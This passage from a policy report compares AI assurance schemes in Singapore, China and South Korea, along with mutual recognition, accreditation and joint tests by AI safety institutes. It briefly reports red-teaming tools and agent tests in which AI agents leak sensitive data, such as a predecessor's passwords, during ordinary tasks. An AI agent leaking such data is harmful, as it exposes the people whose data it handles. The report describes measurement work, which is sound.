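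### Singapore: testing software and a trial run

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework with free software, in 2022. The framework covers eleven principles, such as transparency, fairness and human oversight. For each principle, a company answers questions about its processes and points to evidence, such as a written policy. The software can also run technical tests on the model for fairness, robustness and explainability.

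The company runs AI Verify on its own computers, so it doesn't have to hand over its model or data. The software then produces a report that the company can show to customers. IMDA doesn't set an ethical standard that systems must meet, and it warns that a tested system may still be biased or unsafe. A positive report is therefore a first-party document that includes some measurements, which the NIST framework doesn't guarantee.

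The original software tested models that sort cases or predict numbers from tables and images. It could have checked an older CV tool that used a spreadsheet of qualifications, but not a CV tool built on an LLM. The AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up in 2023 to develop the software with industry, released Project Moonshot for LLMs in 2024.

Moonshot combines benchmarks with red teaming. The tester connects it to a model or application and picks a "recipe", which bundles a dataset, a scoring method and a scale that converts scores into grades from A to E. Moonshot then sends the prompts and reports the results. For red teaming, the tester can write attacks by hand or have the software generate variations.

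Two vendors that run the same recipe with the same settings get figures that a buyer can compare directly. But the ready-made recipes mostly test general properties, such as whether a model produces toxic text. The CV tool could get an A on such a test and still miss half the good nurses. To check whether it does, someone would have to write a recipe with realistic job applications and agreed answers.

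The Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and the foundation launched in February 2025, tried out this more specific kind of testing. It paired 17 organisations that had put generative AI applications to use with 16 specialist testing firms. The pairs tested complete applications, in fields such as health care and finance, and not the models inside them. Each pair decided which risks mattered for its application, then designed tests and ran them. The foundation published the lessons in May 2025:

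- The context determines which risks to test. A pair testing the CV tool would spend its time on missed candidates and unequal treatment, and little on whether the tool can explain how to make a weapon.
- Nobody has the right test data ready. Testers often had to create it, with help from people who knew the field. Real CVs, for example, contain personal data.
- Testing the final output may not be enough. If the CV tool first extracts an applicant's experience and then scores it, checking the two steps separately shows which one went wrong.
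- LLMs can grade large numbers of answers that human experts have no time to read, but people need to check the LLM's grades against their own.

The pilot is good evidence that outside firms can test real applications within a few months. It is much weaker evidence about comparability, because the pairs worked on different applications with different tests. The pilot therefore could not show whether a second tester would have found the same faults. Participation was also voluntary, and vendors with something to hide probably would not have volunteered.

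Singapore has since tried to make the tests more uniform. The foundation drafted a starter kit for testing LLM applications, which covers false statements, undesirable content, data leaks and resistance to hostile prompts. In July 2025 it turned the pilot into a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The CV tool's vendor could join the sandbox with a testing firm and receive a technical report, or run Moonshot itself, but it would not get a certificate or a licence to sell either way.

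### China: question banks and pass marks

Since August 2023, China has required providers to carry out a security assessment of generative AI services that it considers able to shape public opinion or mobilise people. Providers must also file these services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, supports this filing. "GB/T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but providers that need the regulator's approval have good reason to follow it.

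CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the tests in full. They cover 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and content too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical information. The first group includes terrorism and pornography as well as incitement to overthrow the socialist system.

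| What the assessor checks | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 questions on all 31 risks | 1,000 questions for human review and 1,000 for automated review | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks, in both reviews |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions on 17 risks | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |
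| Training data, human review | None | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, automated review | None | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

The third test in the table checks that a model isn't doing well on the content test simply by refusing every awkward question. Its questions have to cover China's political system, history, culture and beliefs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health, and a model that won't discuss these subjects at all will fail.

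The provider must also reject any source of training data with more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content. It must update the question banks at least monthly and keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates weekly. Much of the rest resembles a process standard. The assessor reads policies, checks training records for the people who label data and interviews the person responsible for intellectual property. For most items, the service is non-compliant if it misses any of the expected results.

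This is much more specific than anything in the NIST framework or AI Verify, and a provider knows in advance what it has to achieve. But two providers' scores are still hard to compare, because each can write its own questions and sets its own rules for deciding whether an answer contains a risk. The content bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Those minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and the provider can choose the subjects of the other 870. A system that scores 96% on easy questions, leniently judged, may therefore be less safe than one that scores 91% on hard questions.

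A single pass mark can also hide a serious weakness. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 50 on age discrimination, a service could fail all 50 and still score 97.5%. Chance can also affect the result, because the assessor may draw only 1,000 questions. A service that answers 89% of such questions acceptably would still reach 90% in a sample of that size about one time in six.

Providers can assess themselves or use a third party. The AGORA text *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, a 2024 predecessor of the standard, was also meant for providers assessing themselves. In July 2024, the Financial Times reported that the regulator's officials were also testing companies' models with batches of their own questions. The regulator then publishes the names of the services that have filed, but not their scores, so users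 can't tell how comfortably a service passed.

CSET is unsure how far China can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given the fierce competition among its AI companies. Several of those companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud, helped to write the standard, which lists its drafting organisations and main drafters by name. On this one point China is more open than the European committee writing the AI Act's standards, which publishes no list of participants.

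The CV tool scores applicants for employers, so it would probably fall outside the standard, which defines a generative AI service as one offered to the public. If the vendor also ran a public chatbot that helped people write CVs, it might have to file the chatbot. The assessor would look for sexist or ageist statements in the chatbot's answers. That test would be no use for the scoring tool, which could write polite assessments and still reject women more often than equally qualified men.

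### South Korea: certification by encouragement

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act places extra duties on "high-impact" AI. CSET's translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), includes in this category AI used for evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, "such as employment and loan assessments". The CV tool would almost certainly count as high-impact.

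In the EU, the vendor of such a tool has to complete a conformity assessment before selling it. Under South Korea's Act, providers of high-impact AI should "endeavour to obtain inspection and certification in advance", in the translation that ECIPE's *Korea’s new AI law* uses, but they don't have to succeed. In the official English text from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), Article 30 allows the ministry to help private organisations that verify and certify AI safety and trustworthiness, for example with guidelines, equipment and training.

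The Act does create some demand for certificates, because state bodies that use high-impact AI must give priority to verified or certified products. A vendor therefore has a much stronger commercial reason to get a certificate if it hopes to sell its CV tool to public hospitals than if it has only private customers. Asia Business Daily reports that the government also plans to help companies pay for testing, certification and impact assessments.

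The meaning of such a certificate would depend on the scheme, because the Act sets no fairness measure or pass mark. The Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards body, has offered a voluntary certificate for trustworthy AI since 2023, and other organisations could offer their own with different criteria. A public hospital therefore could not assume that all "certified" tools had met the same standard.

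The vendor also has firmer duties to manage the tool's risks, protect users and make sure that people can oversee it. Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act* lists what a company would have to put on its website under the draft decree: the main points of its risk management plan, how it explains the AI's results, how it protects users, and the name and contact details of the person in charge. An employer could read this before buying the tool and learn a fair amount about the vendor's procedures, but it would not find selection rates.

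As with certification, the vendor has a duty only to try to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights in advance. Enforcement will be light at first, because the government has suspended fines for at least a year. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* adds that officials will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation. Systematic discrimination in hiring might count as a human rights violation, but without published selection rates, few people would be able to report it.

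### The five approaches side by side

The table covers national arrangements only. Its last row shows the document that the CV tool's vendor would probably have at the end.

| | United Kingdom | United States | Singapore | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object assessed | Whatever the vendor and the assurance firm agree on | An organisation's management of AI risks | A model or a complete application, plus the company's processes | A public generative AI service and its training data | A high-impact AI system and the company's safeguards |
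| Requirement | The terms of the contract | 72 outcomes, with no thresholds | Eleven principles and optional tests, with no general pass mark | 31 risks, with numerical pass marks | Legal duties on risk and oversight, plus the criteria of any voluntary scheme |
| Assessor | A private firm | The organisation, or someone it hires | The company or a testing firm | The provider or a third party, then the regulator | The company, plus a certification body if it wants a certificate |
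| Legal effect | None | None nationally, but a possible defence in Texas | None | Supports a compulsory filing | Certificate optional, but state bodies give certified products priority |
| What the public sees | Whatever the vendor releases | Whatever the organisation releases | Whatever the company releases | The names of filed services, without scores | A summary of the company's safeguards |
| Document for the CV tool | A private assurance report | An internal risk file | A technical test report | Probably none | A statement on the vendor's website, and perhaps a certificate |

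## Can one jurisdiction accept another's assessment?

Suppose the CV tool's vendor has a New York bias audit and a Singaporean test report, and wants to sell the tool in a third country. How much work these documents save depends on what the authority there will accept. The table lists four degrees of acceptance, from weakest to strongest.

| Degree | What the authority accepts | What it still decides itself | Example outside AI |
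|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words | Two provisions deal with the same subject | Everything else | Tables that link rival information security frameworks |
| Accepting test data | The measurements | What they mean, and whether they are good enough | Chemical safety tests in OECD countries |
| Accepting certificates | A foreign body's verdict that a product meets the authority's rules | What the rules are | Radio equipment under some EU trade agreements |
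| Treating rules as equivalent | Compliance with foreign rules in place of its own | Whether the foreign rules remain good enough | EU decisions on other countries' data protection |

OECD countries have accepted each other's chemical safety data since 1981, provided the laboratory follows agreed test guidelines and good laboratory practice. A company that tests a pesticide in Japan doesn't have to repeat the animal tests for Germany, but the German authorities still judge whether the pesticide is safe enough to sell.

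Treating another jurisdiction's rules as equivalent saves the most work, but a court or a government can suddenly end the arrangement. The European Commission has found that Japan and South Korea, among others, protect personal data about as well as the EU does, so companies can send data there without extra safeguards. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two such findings about the United States, in 2015 and 2020.

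So far, authorities have mostly just matched their AI terminology. Vendors can sometimes reuse foreign test data, but nobody has promised to accept it. The CV tool's vendor assesses itself under the AI Act, so it can include the Singaporean laboratory's results in its technical documentation, though they may not satisfy the authorities.

### What a crosswalk preserves and loses

A crosswalk is a table that matches the provisions of one framework to those of another. In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's IMDA published a joint crosswalk between AI Verify and the NIST framework. Singapore has also mapped AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, and NIST offers a crosswalk from its framework to the final draft of that standard. A company that has documented how it meets one of the three can therefore see roughly how much of the other two it already meets.

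Under Govern 1.3, one of NIST's 72 outcomes, an organisation has procedures for deciding how much risk management it needs, based on how much risk it tolerates. NIST matches this outcome to three clauses of ISO/IEC 42001: 6.1.1 (general), 6.1.2 (risk assessment) and 6.1.3 (risk treatment).

The match preserves the subject. A vendor that follows either document has to decide what risk it will accept and plan its work accordingly, so it can use the same internal paper on bias in the CV tool for both. But the match loses a good deal:

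- An outside auditor checks the ISO/IEC clauses before certification, whereas the vendor can declare for itself that it has achieved Govern 1.3.
- Clause 6.1.3 requires a statement of applicability and managers' acceptance of the remaining risk. A vendor could achieve Govern 1.3 without either, so the match is more useful to a vendor moving from ISO/IEC 42001 to the NIST framework than to one going the other way.
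- NIST also matches its next outcome, on transparent risk policies and controls, to clauses 6.1.2 and 6.1.3. An auditor's finding on clause 6.1.2 therefore doesn't settle which of the two outcomes the vendor has achieved.
- Neither document sets a tolerance, so vendors with very different limits on bias can match in every row.

Using two crosswalks in a row loses even more information. Suppose an AI Verify question about choosing a fairness measure partly overlaps with a NIST outcome on evaluating and documenting bias, and that outcome partly overlaps with an ISO/IEC clause on keeping records. The question and the clause may have nothing in common, even though the crosswalks link them.

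Crosswalks would be more useful if each row also recorded which provision is broader, what the narrower one leaves out and what evidence each requires. Even then, a crosswalk could only help the vendor prepare for a second assessment.

### From peer evaluation to certificate

To accept a foreign certificate, a buyer has to trust the body that issued it. For management system certificates, this trust rests on a chain of checks:

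1. Accreditation bodies evaluate each other. For example, a team from other countries examines the Singapore Accreditation Council against ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies.
2. The accreditation body assesses a certification body against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, and against ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI.
3. The certification body audits the CV tool's vendor against ISO/IEC 42001 and issues a certificate.
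4. An employer abroad relies on the certificate because its own country's accreditation body has signed the same arrangement.

Regional groups organise the peer evaluations. The Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation (APAC) has 70 members, 63 of which have signed its arrangement, and it re-evaluates each signatory at least every four years. Its European counterpart, the European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), planned 21 evaluations for 2026 and had carried out 12 by the end of June, according to EA (2026).

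APAC's signatories promise to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own, but they can't make that promise on behalf of their governments. DAkkS (2026) points out that declarations of conformity gain mutual recognition only if a law or a contract refers to the accreditation arrangement. Without such a law or contract, a Singaporean hospital can accept a vendor's Canadian certificate, ignore it or ask for another.

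Accreditation bodies observe some audits, but no step in the chain requires two certification bodies to audit the same vendor independently. Peer evaluation makes an incompetent audit less likely, but it doesn't show that two competent auditors would agree.

### One global organisation since January 2026

The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) used to run the worldwide arrangement for laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran the one for certification bodies. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), a non-profit society registered in New Zealand, replaced both. IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026) explains that a single arrangement now covers everything the two old ones did, and that the regional groups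 continue their peer evaluations.

The merger changes little for certificate holders at first. Existing accreditations remain valid, and in *The Transition to Global ACI*, ANAB, the American accreditation body, expects the old IAF and ILAC marks to remain in use until at least 1 January 2029. In the longer run, a single arrangement could suit AI, because a thorough assessment of the CV tool would need both a laboratory's test report and a certification body's audit.

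DAkkS did not join Global ACI immediately. It attended the April 2026 meeting only as an observer, because Germany wanted the statutes changed first. The European group had objected that Global ACI might compete in the market and that its rules might conflict with national law. EA's *Highlights of the 60th General Assembly* (2026) describes a new draft that gives national law precedence and rules out such competition. Global ACI scheduled a vote on the amendments for 18 June 2026, and the German economics ministry will decide whether DAkkS joins.

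### "Equally reliable" or "equivalent"?

The global arrangement recognises certificates at two levels, which IAF called main scopes and sub-scopes. A main scope covers a whole kind of certification, such as management system certification. IAF's *Scopes* describes certificates within a main scope as "equally reliable" because the certification bodies conform to the same standard. Within a sub-scope, the certified organisations, products or people also share a standard of their own, so it describes their certificates as "equivalent".

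IAF arranged the relevant standards in five levels. Information security has a recognised sub-scope, so it makes a useful comparison with AI.

| Level | Information security | AI management |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard for accreditation bodies | ISO/IEC 17011 | ISO/IEC 17011 |
| 2. Activity | Management systems certification | Management systems certification |
| 3. General standard for certification bodies | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
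| 4. Specialised standard for certification bodies | ISO/IEC 27006 | ISO/IEC 42006 |
| 5. Standard for the certified organisation | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| In IAF's final list of sub-scopes? | Yes | No |

AI management systems therefore had no global sub-scope when IAF closed, and there was no sign of one by mid-2026. Under its *Approved Resolutions* (2025), Global ACI took over the scopes as they stood on 31 December 2025. In April 2026 it recognised the European group for two more sub-scopes, covering product carbon footprints and a standard for cash-and-carry wholesalers.

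The Asia-Pacific group is further ahead. Its regional arrangement included AI management systems among its scopes as of September 2025, according to a summary by APAC (2026), but members have to qualify for each sub-scope individually. ANAB has signed the Asia-Pacific arrangement and, according to its *ISO/IEC 42001*, offers accreditation to bodies that certify against that standard. Yet ANAB's *International Recognition* lists no AI sub-scope under the global, Asia-Pacific or Inter-American arrangements. An American and a Singaporean certificate for AI management may therefore both come from accredited bodies but not be formally recognized as equivalent.

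The lack of a sub-scope matters to anyone writing a law or a tender. *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), a letter republished by NATA, Australia's accreditation body, explains that Global ACI recommends a model clause requiring certificates from bodies accredited under its arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope". A health ministry that copied this clause into a tender for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates might find that, on a strict reading, no vendor could comply. Until a sub-scope exists, the ministry would do better to require accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from a body recognised for management systems certification in general.

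The delay isn't unusual. ISO published its anti-bribery standard in 2016, but IAF's *GA Resolutions* records the matching sub-scope only in 2025. Accreditation bodies then joined quickly, 24 of them between the 2024 and 2025 assemblies. ISO/IEC 42001 dates from December 2023 and ISO/IEC 42006 from July 2025, so AI could still get its own sub-scope faster than anti-bribery did.

Certification bodies may hold several accreditations. In March 2026, BSI (2026) announced that it had become the first body accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by all three of the American, British and Dutch accreditation bodies. With complete mutual recognition, one accreditation would have been enough. The extra two may be partly marketing, but BSI presumably expects some customers to prefer an accreditation mark they know.

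Even if certificates were formally equivalent, they would cover the vendor's management system and not its tool, as Sartoretto (2025) notes in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, an article on the first Canadian accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of any management system, so it doesn't by itself require auditors to know about AI. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, including specialised knowledge of AI and clear rules for conducting the audits (ISO, 2025). Schemes for certifying AI products can also use ISO/IEC 42006.

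The standard also tightens the rules on conflicts of interest. India's accreditation board, NABCB, quotes them in its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026). A certification body can't consult for a vendor it audits or recommend particular AI systems to it. It may visit beforehand to settle the audit's scope and see whether the vendor is ready, but it can't run a rehearsal that shortens the real audit. These rules matter because the field has few experts, and the person best able to audit a vendor may have advised it the year before.

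Accreditation bodies adopted the standard at different times. Singapore began assessing certification bodies against the final draft in February 2025, according to the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025). In Europe, EA (2025) made the published version mandatory for its members in November 2025. Two accredited certificates from 2025 may therefore come from certification bodies that were assessed against different criteria.

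Some ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are issued without accreditation. In its *Second call for expression of interest in the accreditation of Artificial Intelligence*, UKAS, the British accreditation body, asked certifiers how many of these they had issued and in which countries. It also asked for example certificates and an explanation of how certifiers set the scope. A foreign buyer should check whether a certificate is accredited and how its scope was set before relying on it.

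ISO/IEC 42006 thus improves one of the five conditions for comparing assessments, the competence of the assessor.

### Agreements between governments

Governments can commit their authorities to accepting a certificate, whereas accreditation bodies can only recommend that they accept it. Under Article 39 of the AI Act, an assessment body outside the EU may do the work of a notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU. The body must also meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The Act's preamble encourages the Commission to pursue such agreements.

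The EU has mutual recognition agreements on conformity assessment with Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States. Each covers a list of sectors, such as radio equipment, machinery or medicines, and none of the lists includes assessments under the AI Act. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) counts the lack of mutual recognition agreements among the main obstacles to using one AI assessment in several countries.

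Mutual recognition agreements let a body in one jurisdiction assess products against another jurisdiction's rules, which is narrower than their name suggests. When a Japanese body certifies radio equipment for Europe, it checks the equipment against European rules. A similar agreement on AI between the EU and South Korea would let a Korean body assess emotion-recognition software against the AI Act. The developer would then not need to use a European notified body, but the EU would still not accept a certificate of compliance with Korean law.

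Article 39 makes no difference for the CV tool, because hiring tools go through internal control. A vendor in Seoul can assess its own product and sign the declaration just as a vendor in Paris can, although it must also appoint a representative in the EU. The EU therefore accepts a foreign company's assessment of its own hiring tool but not an independent foreign body's assessment of emotion-recognition software. This is because the EU can hold the company liable for a false declaration, whereas a notified body's certificate has legal force that the EU gives only to bodies it can supervise.

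An agreement that depends on matching laws can break down when one side changes its rules. The EU and Switzerland had not updated the medical chapter of their agreement when the EU's new medical device rules took effect in May 2021, so Swiss manufacturers suddenly needed a representative in the EU. The EU amended the AI Act before its high-risk rules had applied, so an agreement on AI would need a quick way to keep up with changes in the law.

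The EU's carbon border levy is another reason for doubt. Importers of goods such as steel and cement need an independent verifier to check the emissions from producing those goods. The global accreditation arrangement covers several kinds of greenhouse gas verification, yet EU law requires the verifier to be accredited by a European body, even if it works in India. EA is helping foreign verifiers find one. If the EU doesn't rely on foreign accreditation for checking carbon emissions, it seems unlikely to rely on it soon for assessing fairness in AI.

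For recognition to be mutual, potential partners also need to be able to assess AI systems themselves. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), examined how ready 24 countries were to govern the most advanced AI as of August 2026. Most had suitable institutions but were weaker at evaluating systems and verifying compliance. A country without competent assessment bodies could accept European certificates but would have few of its own for the EU to recognise.

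### Two precedents

The Common Criteria are international criteria for evaluating the security of IT products. The maker of a firewall, for example, states which threats it should withstand. A laboratory examines and tests the firewall, and a national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Evaluation assurance levels from 1 to 7 describe how thorough the examination was, not how secure the firewall is.

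Around thirty countries, including the United States, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, have signed an arrangement to recognise these certificates. In 2014 they lowered the general limit for recognition from level 4 to level 2. They recognise certificates above level 2 only if the product follows a profile that countries and companies have written together for that type of product, with its own requirements and tests. The signatories made these changes because they wanted more comparable and reproducible results. They can still refuse to recognise a certificate on grounds of national security.

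At level 2, the laboratory reads the specification and an outline of the design, repeats some of the maker's tests and tries attacks that need little skill. It doesn't have to examine source code until level 4. Countries agreed most easily on the shallower examinations because these leave less to the evaluator's judgement. They are likely to have similar trouble agreeing on deeper assessments of AI, because a foreign authority would find it harder to check conclusions that depend on full access to a model.

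Some disagreements remain even after decades of practice. The EU now has its own certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, and in April 2026 EA held a workshop because national accreditation bodies still needed to harmonise how they accredit the scheme's laboratories.

Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States use one audit of a manufacturer's quality management system. The auditor checks the system against ISO 13485, the international standard for medical device quality management, and against any further requirements in each country's law. All auditors use the same procedure and grade faults on the same scale. The regulators jointly approve the auditing organisations and continue to monitor their work.

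Each regulator then decides what to do with the report. Canada requires an audit under the programme for all but the lowest-risk devices, while the US Food and Drug Administration accepts the audit in place of a routine inspection but can still inspect a factory if it suspects a problem. The EU takes part only as an observer. The audit doesn't approve the devices, so a heart monitor may still need separate permission in each country.

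| Condition | Common Criteria | Medical device audits | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared requirements | Common criteria, with joint profiles for some products | ISO 13485, plus national additions | For management systems, outside the EU's own standard; not for AI systems |
| Shared method | A common evaluation manual | One audit procedure and one scale for faults | In part: methods exist for classifiers, but the main standard for testing text-generating AI is unfinished |
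| Supervision of assessors | Countries review each other's certification bodies | Regulators approve and check auditors together | In part: accreditation covers certifiers of management systems |
| A stable object | A named version and configuration | The manufacturer's processes | For management systems; less so for an LLM-based tool |
| Authorities with a use for the result | Government buyers want certified products | All five regulators require quality systems | Barely: the EU requires a quality system, and South Korean state bodies give certified AI priority |

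AI comes closer to meeting the conditions of the medical device programme. One auditor could visit the CV tool's vendor, check a common core of risk management, record-keeping and incident handling, and then add a European module based on EN 18286 and a Korean one on the duties for high-impact AI. The European Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act doesn't rule this out, because the audit could report on each set of rules separately. Demand is the harder problem, because few countries yet require AI vendors to have any management audit. The five medical regulators, by contrast, already required quality systems and wanted to stop inspecting the same factories repeatedly.

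### Where recognition could start

Faveri and colleagues, whose work Google's philanthropic arm funded, propose a broader programme. Standards bodies would write shared crosswalks between the AI Act, the OECD's AI principles and ISO/IEC 42001. Vendors would get separate certificates for their management systems and their products, and the accreditation arrangements would extend to both. Governments would create demand for certified systems by favouring them in procurement. Countries would share a small core of standards and add their own requirements.

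A core of common standards would let two authorities share data about the CV tool, but even with identical data they could still disagree about whether it is fair. The comparison with the internet is therefore weaker than it looks, because engineers can see whether a message has arrived.

NanoDefine, a European nanomaterials project and one of the report's case studies, is a better model. In 2011 the European Commission recommended a definition of "nanomaterial", but laboratories used inconsistent methods to decide which materials met it. Researchers, industry laboratories and regulators then developed validated measurement procedures and software to help companies choose among them. For AI, accreditation for management systems has advanced faster than work on measurement. Extending the accreditation arrangements to AI products now would mean recognising assessments based on different tests.

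The precedents suggest starting with test data. Two authorities could agree on a format for reporting the CV tool's results that includes the exact release, the applicant pool and the counts for each group. Each would still judge fairness by its own rules and check for itself whether recruiters can overrule the tool. Laboratories would first have to show that they get similar counts from the same release. National AI institutes have begun to explore, through joint tests, whether different testers get similar results from the same LLM.

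## Do different testers get the same result from the same model?

In the first experiment of this kind, in October and November 2024, AI safety institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an LLM that Meta had released for anyone to download. They did this for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network accepted tests on which good models already scored close to the maximum, because it wanted to learn about testing rather than about Llama (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

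### One model, three scores

GSM8K is a set of primary-school maths word problems. All three institutes showed Llama eight solved examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. SQuAD 2.0 gives the model a passage and questions about it, some of which can't be answered from the passage. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one figure, calculated as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

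| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after corrections | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). For a score near 95%, that is √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 1,319), or about 0.6 percentage points. Singapore's first score was 4.9 points below the British one and 6.5 below the American one, roughly five and seven times the standard error of such a difference. Chance in the choice of questions can't explain gaps that large, especially because the institutes used the same benchmark.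 An unusually hard set of questions would have lowered all three scores.

The institutes exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to output parsing, in which a program picks the final answer out of the model's text, and to the token limit, which caps the length of a response and can cut a model off before it reaches its answer. With both corrected, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, a gain of about 83 questions. The standard deviation of the three scores fell from 3.4 points to 0.9.

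If a buyer had required a score of at least 90%, Llama would have failed in Singapore and passed in the other two countries until the teams found the fault. With a requirement of 95%, the result would have depended on the tester even after the fault was found, because the British score was just below 95%.

Singapore's institute would have had little reason to doubt its first score if it had worked alone. The standard error was only 0.8 points, but it accounts for the choice of questions, not for software mistakes. Comparing scores can also miss a mistake that all the teams share. The teams looked for a fault because one score stood out, so if all three had used the same faulty parser, they would have agreed on a wrong score and probably stopped there.

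On SQuAD 2.0, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The American team spent extra time optimising its prompt, and the model scored 9.4 points higher than in the British team's test. Neither score is a mistake, because the British score is closer to what a user gets from a simple request and the American score is closer to what an engineer gets after working on the prompt.

The network lists many other small choices that can change a score: the copy of the benchmark, the version of the model and how much it was compressed, the hardware, the temperature and the scoring method. A test report that names only the model and the benchmark omits all of these.

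### Two laboratories for the same agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email and databases, are harder to test the same way twice. Each test needs a simulated office with files, colleagues and software, and two laboratories will rarely build the same one.

The Korean and Singaporean institutes examined this question in a joint test of whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary work. For example, an agent might send a new employee a welcome email and attach a file containing her predecessor's passwords. *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), from Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI), describes the first round. Each institute ran three models through 11 scenarios, ten times each, in its own test environment, for a total of 660 runs. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent met every criterion for both correctness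 and safety.

| | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 39% | 8% |
| Model B | 14% | 3% |
| Model C | 2% | 0% |

A buyer who only wanted the best agent would have chosen the same one from either laboratory's results. But Model A succeeded almost five times as often in Singapore as at the other laboratory, so an authority requiring a success rate of at least 30% would have approved it based on the Singapore report and rejected it based on the other.

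Singapore AISI attributes the gap to differences in set-up and in scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools and keeps it working through a task. Marking was probably not the main cause. Both institutes used an LLM as a judge and had people check a tenth of the runs. The judge disagreed with the human reviewers at almost the same rates at both institutes, 6% and 7% on correctness and 18% on safety.

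Two results can also look alike when the evidence behind them is very different. Model C met 64% of the safety criteria in Singapore and 60% in Korea. However, the institutes excluded a criterion from the percentage as "not applicable" if the agent never reached the step at which it could have leaked anything. They excluded 26% of Model C's safety criteria in Singapore and 82% in Korea, so Korea's 60% is based on 47 judgements, compared with 293 in Singapore. Most of the time in Korea, Model C failed before it found any data, so the test could not show whether it would have handled the data carefully.

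*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a second round with three different models. Each institute designed six scenarios, and both ran all twelve. They shared the scoring criteria and used the same LLM as the judge and as the simulated user. But they built their test software separately and deliberately kept some differences to see which findings would hold despite them. In Singapore the simulated user answered the agent in conversation, while in Korea the agent had to call a tool to ask a question. Korea also connected some tasks to live services, such as a real Slack workspace.

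The two laboratories' results were closer this time. Over all twelve scenarios, Model A was fully correct and safe in 19% of Singapore's completed runs and 17.5% of Korea's, and Model C in 21% of Singapore's and 22.5% of Korea's. The results for Model B still differed widely, at 48% in Singapore and 33% in Korea. Better coordination may have helped, but the models and most of the scenarios had also changed.

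The ranking was less stable than in the first round. On Singapore's six scenarios, Model B had the highest share of runs without a correctness error when Singapore tested it (58%) and the lowest when Korea did (35%). With 60 runs per model, each percentage has a standard error of about six points. Korea's ranking is therefore uncertain, since the other two models scored 42% and 43% in its tests, but the 23-point gap between Model B's two results is hard to attribute to chance.

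Model B's safety results, by contrast, were similar in both countries. On those six scenarios it met every applicable safety criterion in all 60 of Singapore's runs and in 59 of Korea's. A buyer could rely on the finding that Model B was the most careful with data, but not on the finding that it was the most capable. Baek and colleagues conclude that independently built test software makes results hard to reproduce even when the scenarios are the same. Several things differed at once, so they can't say which mattered most for Model B.

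### How to measure agreement between judges

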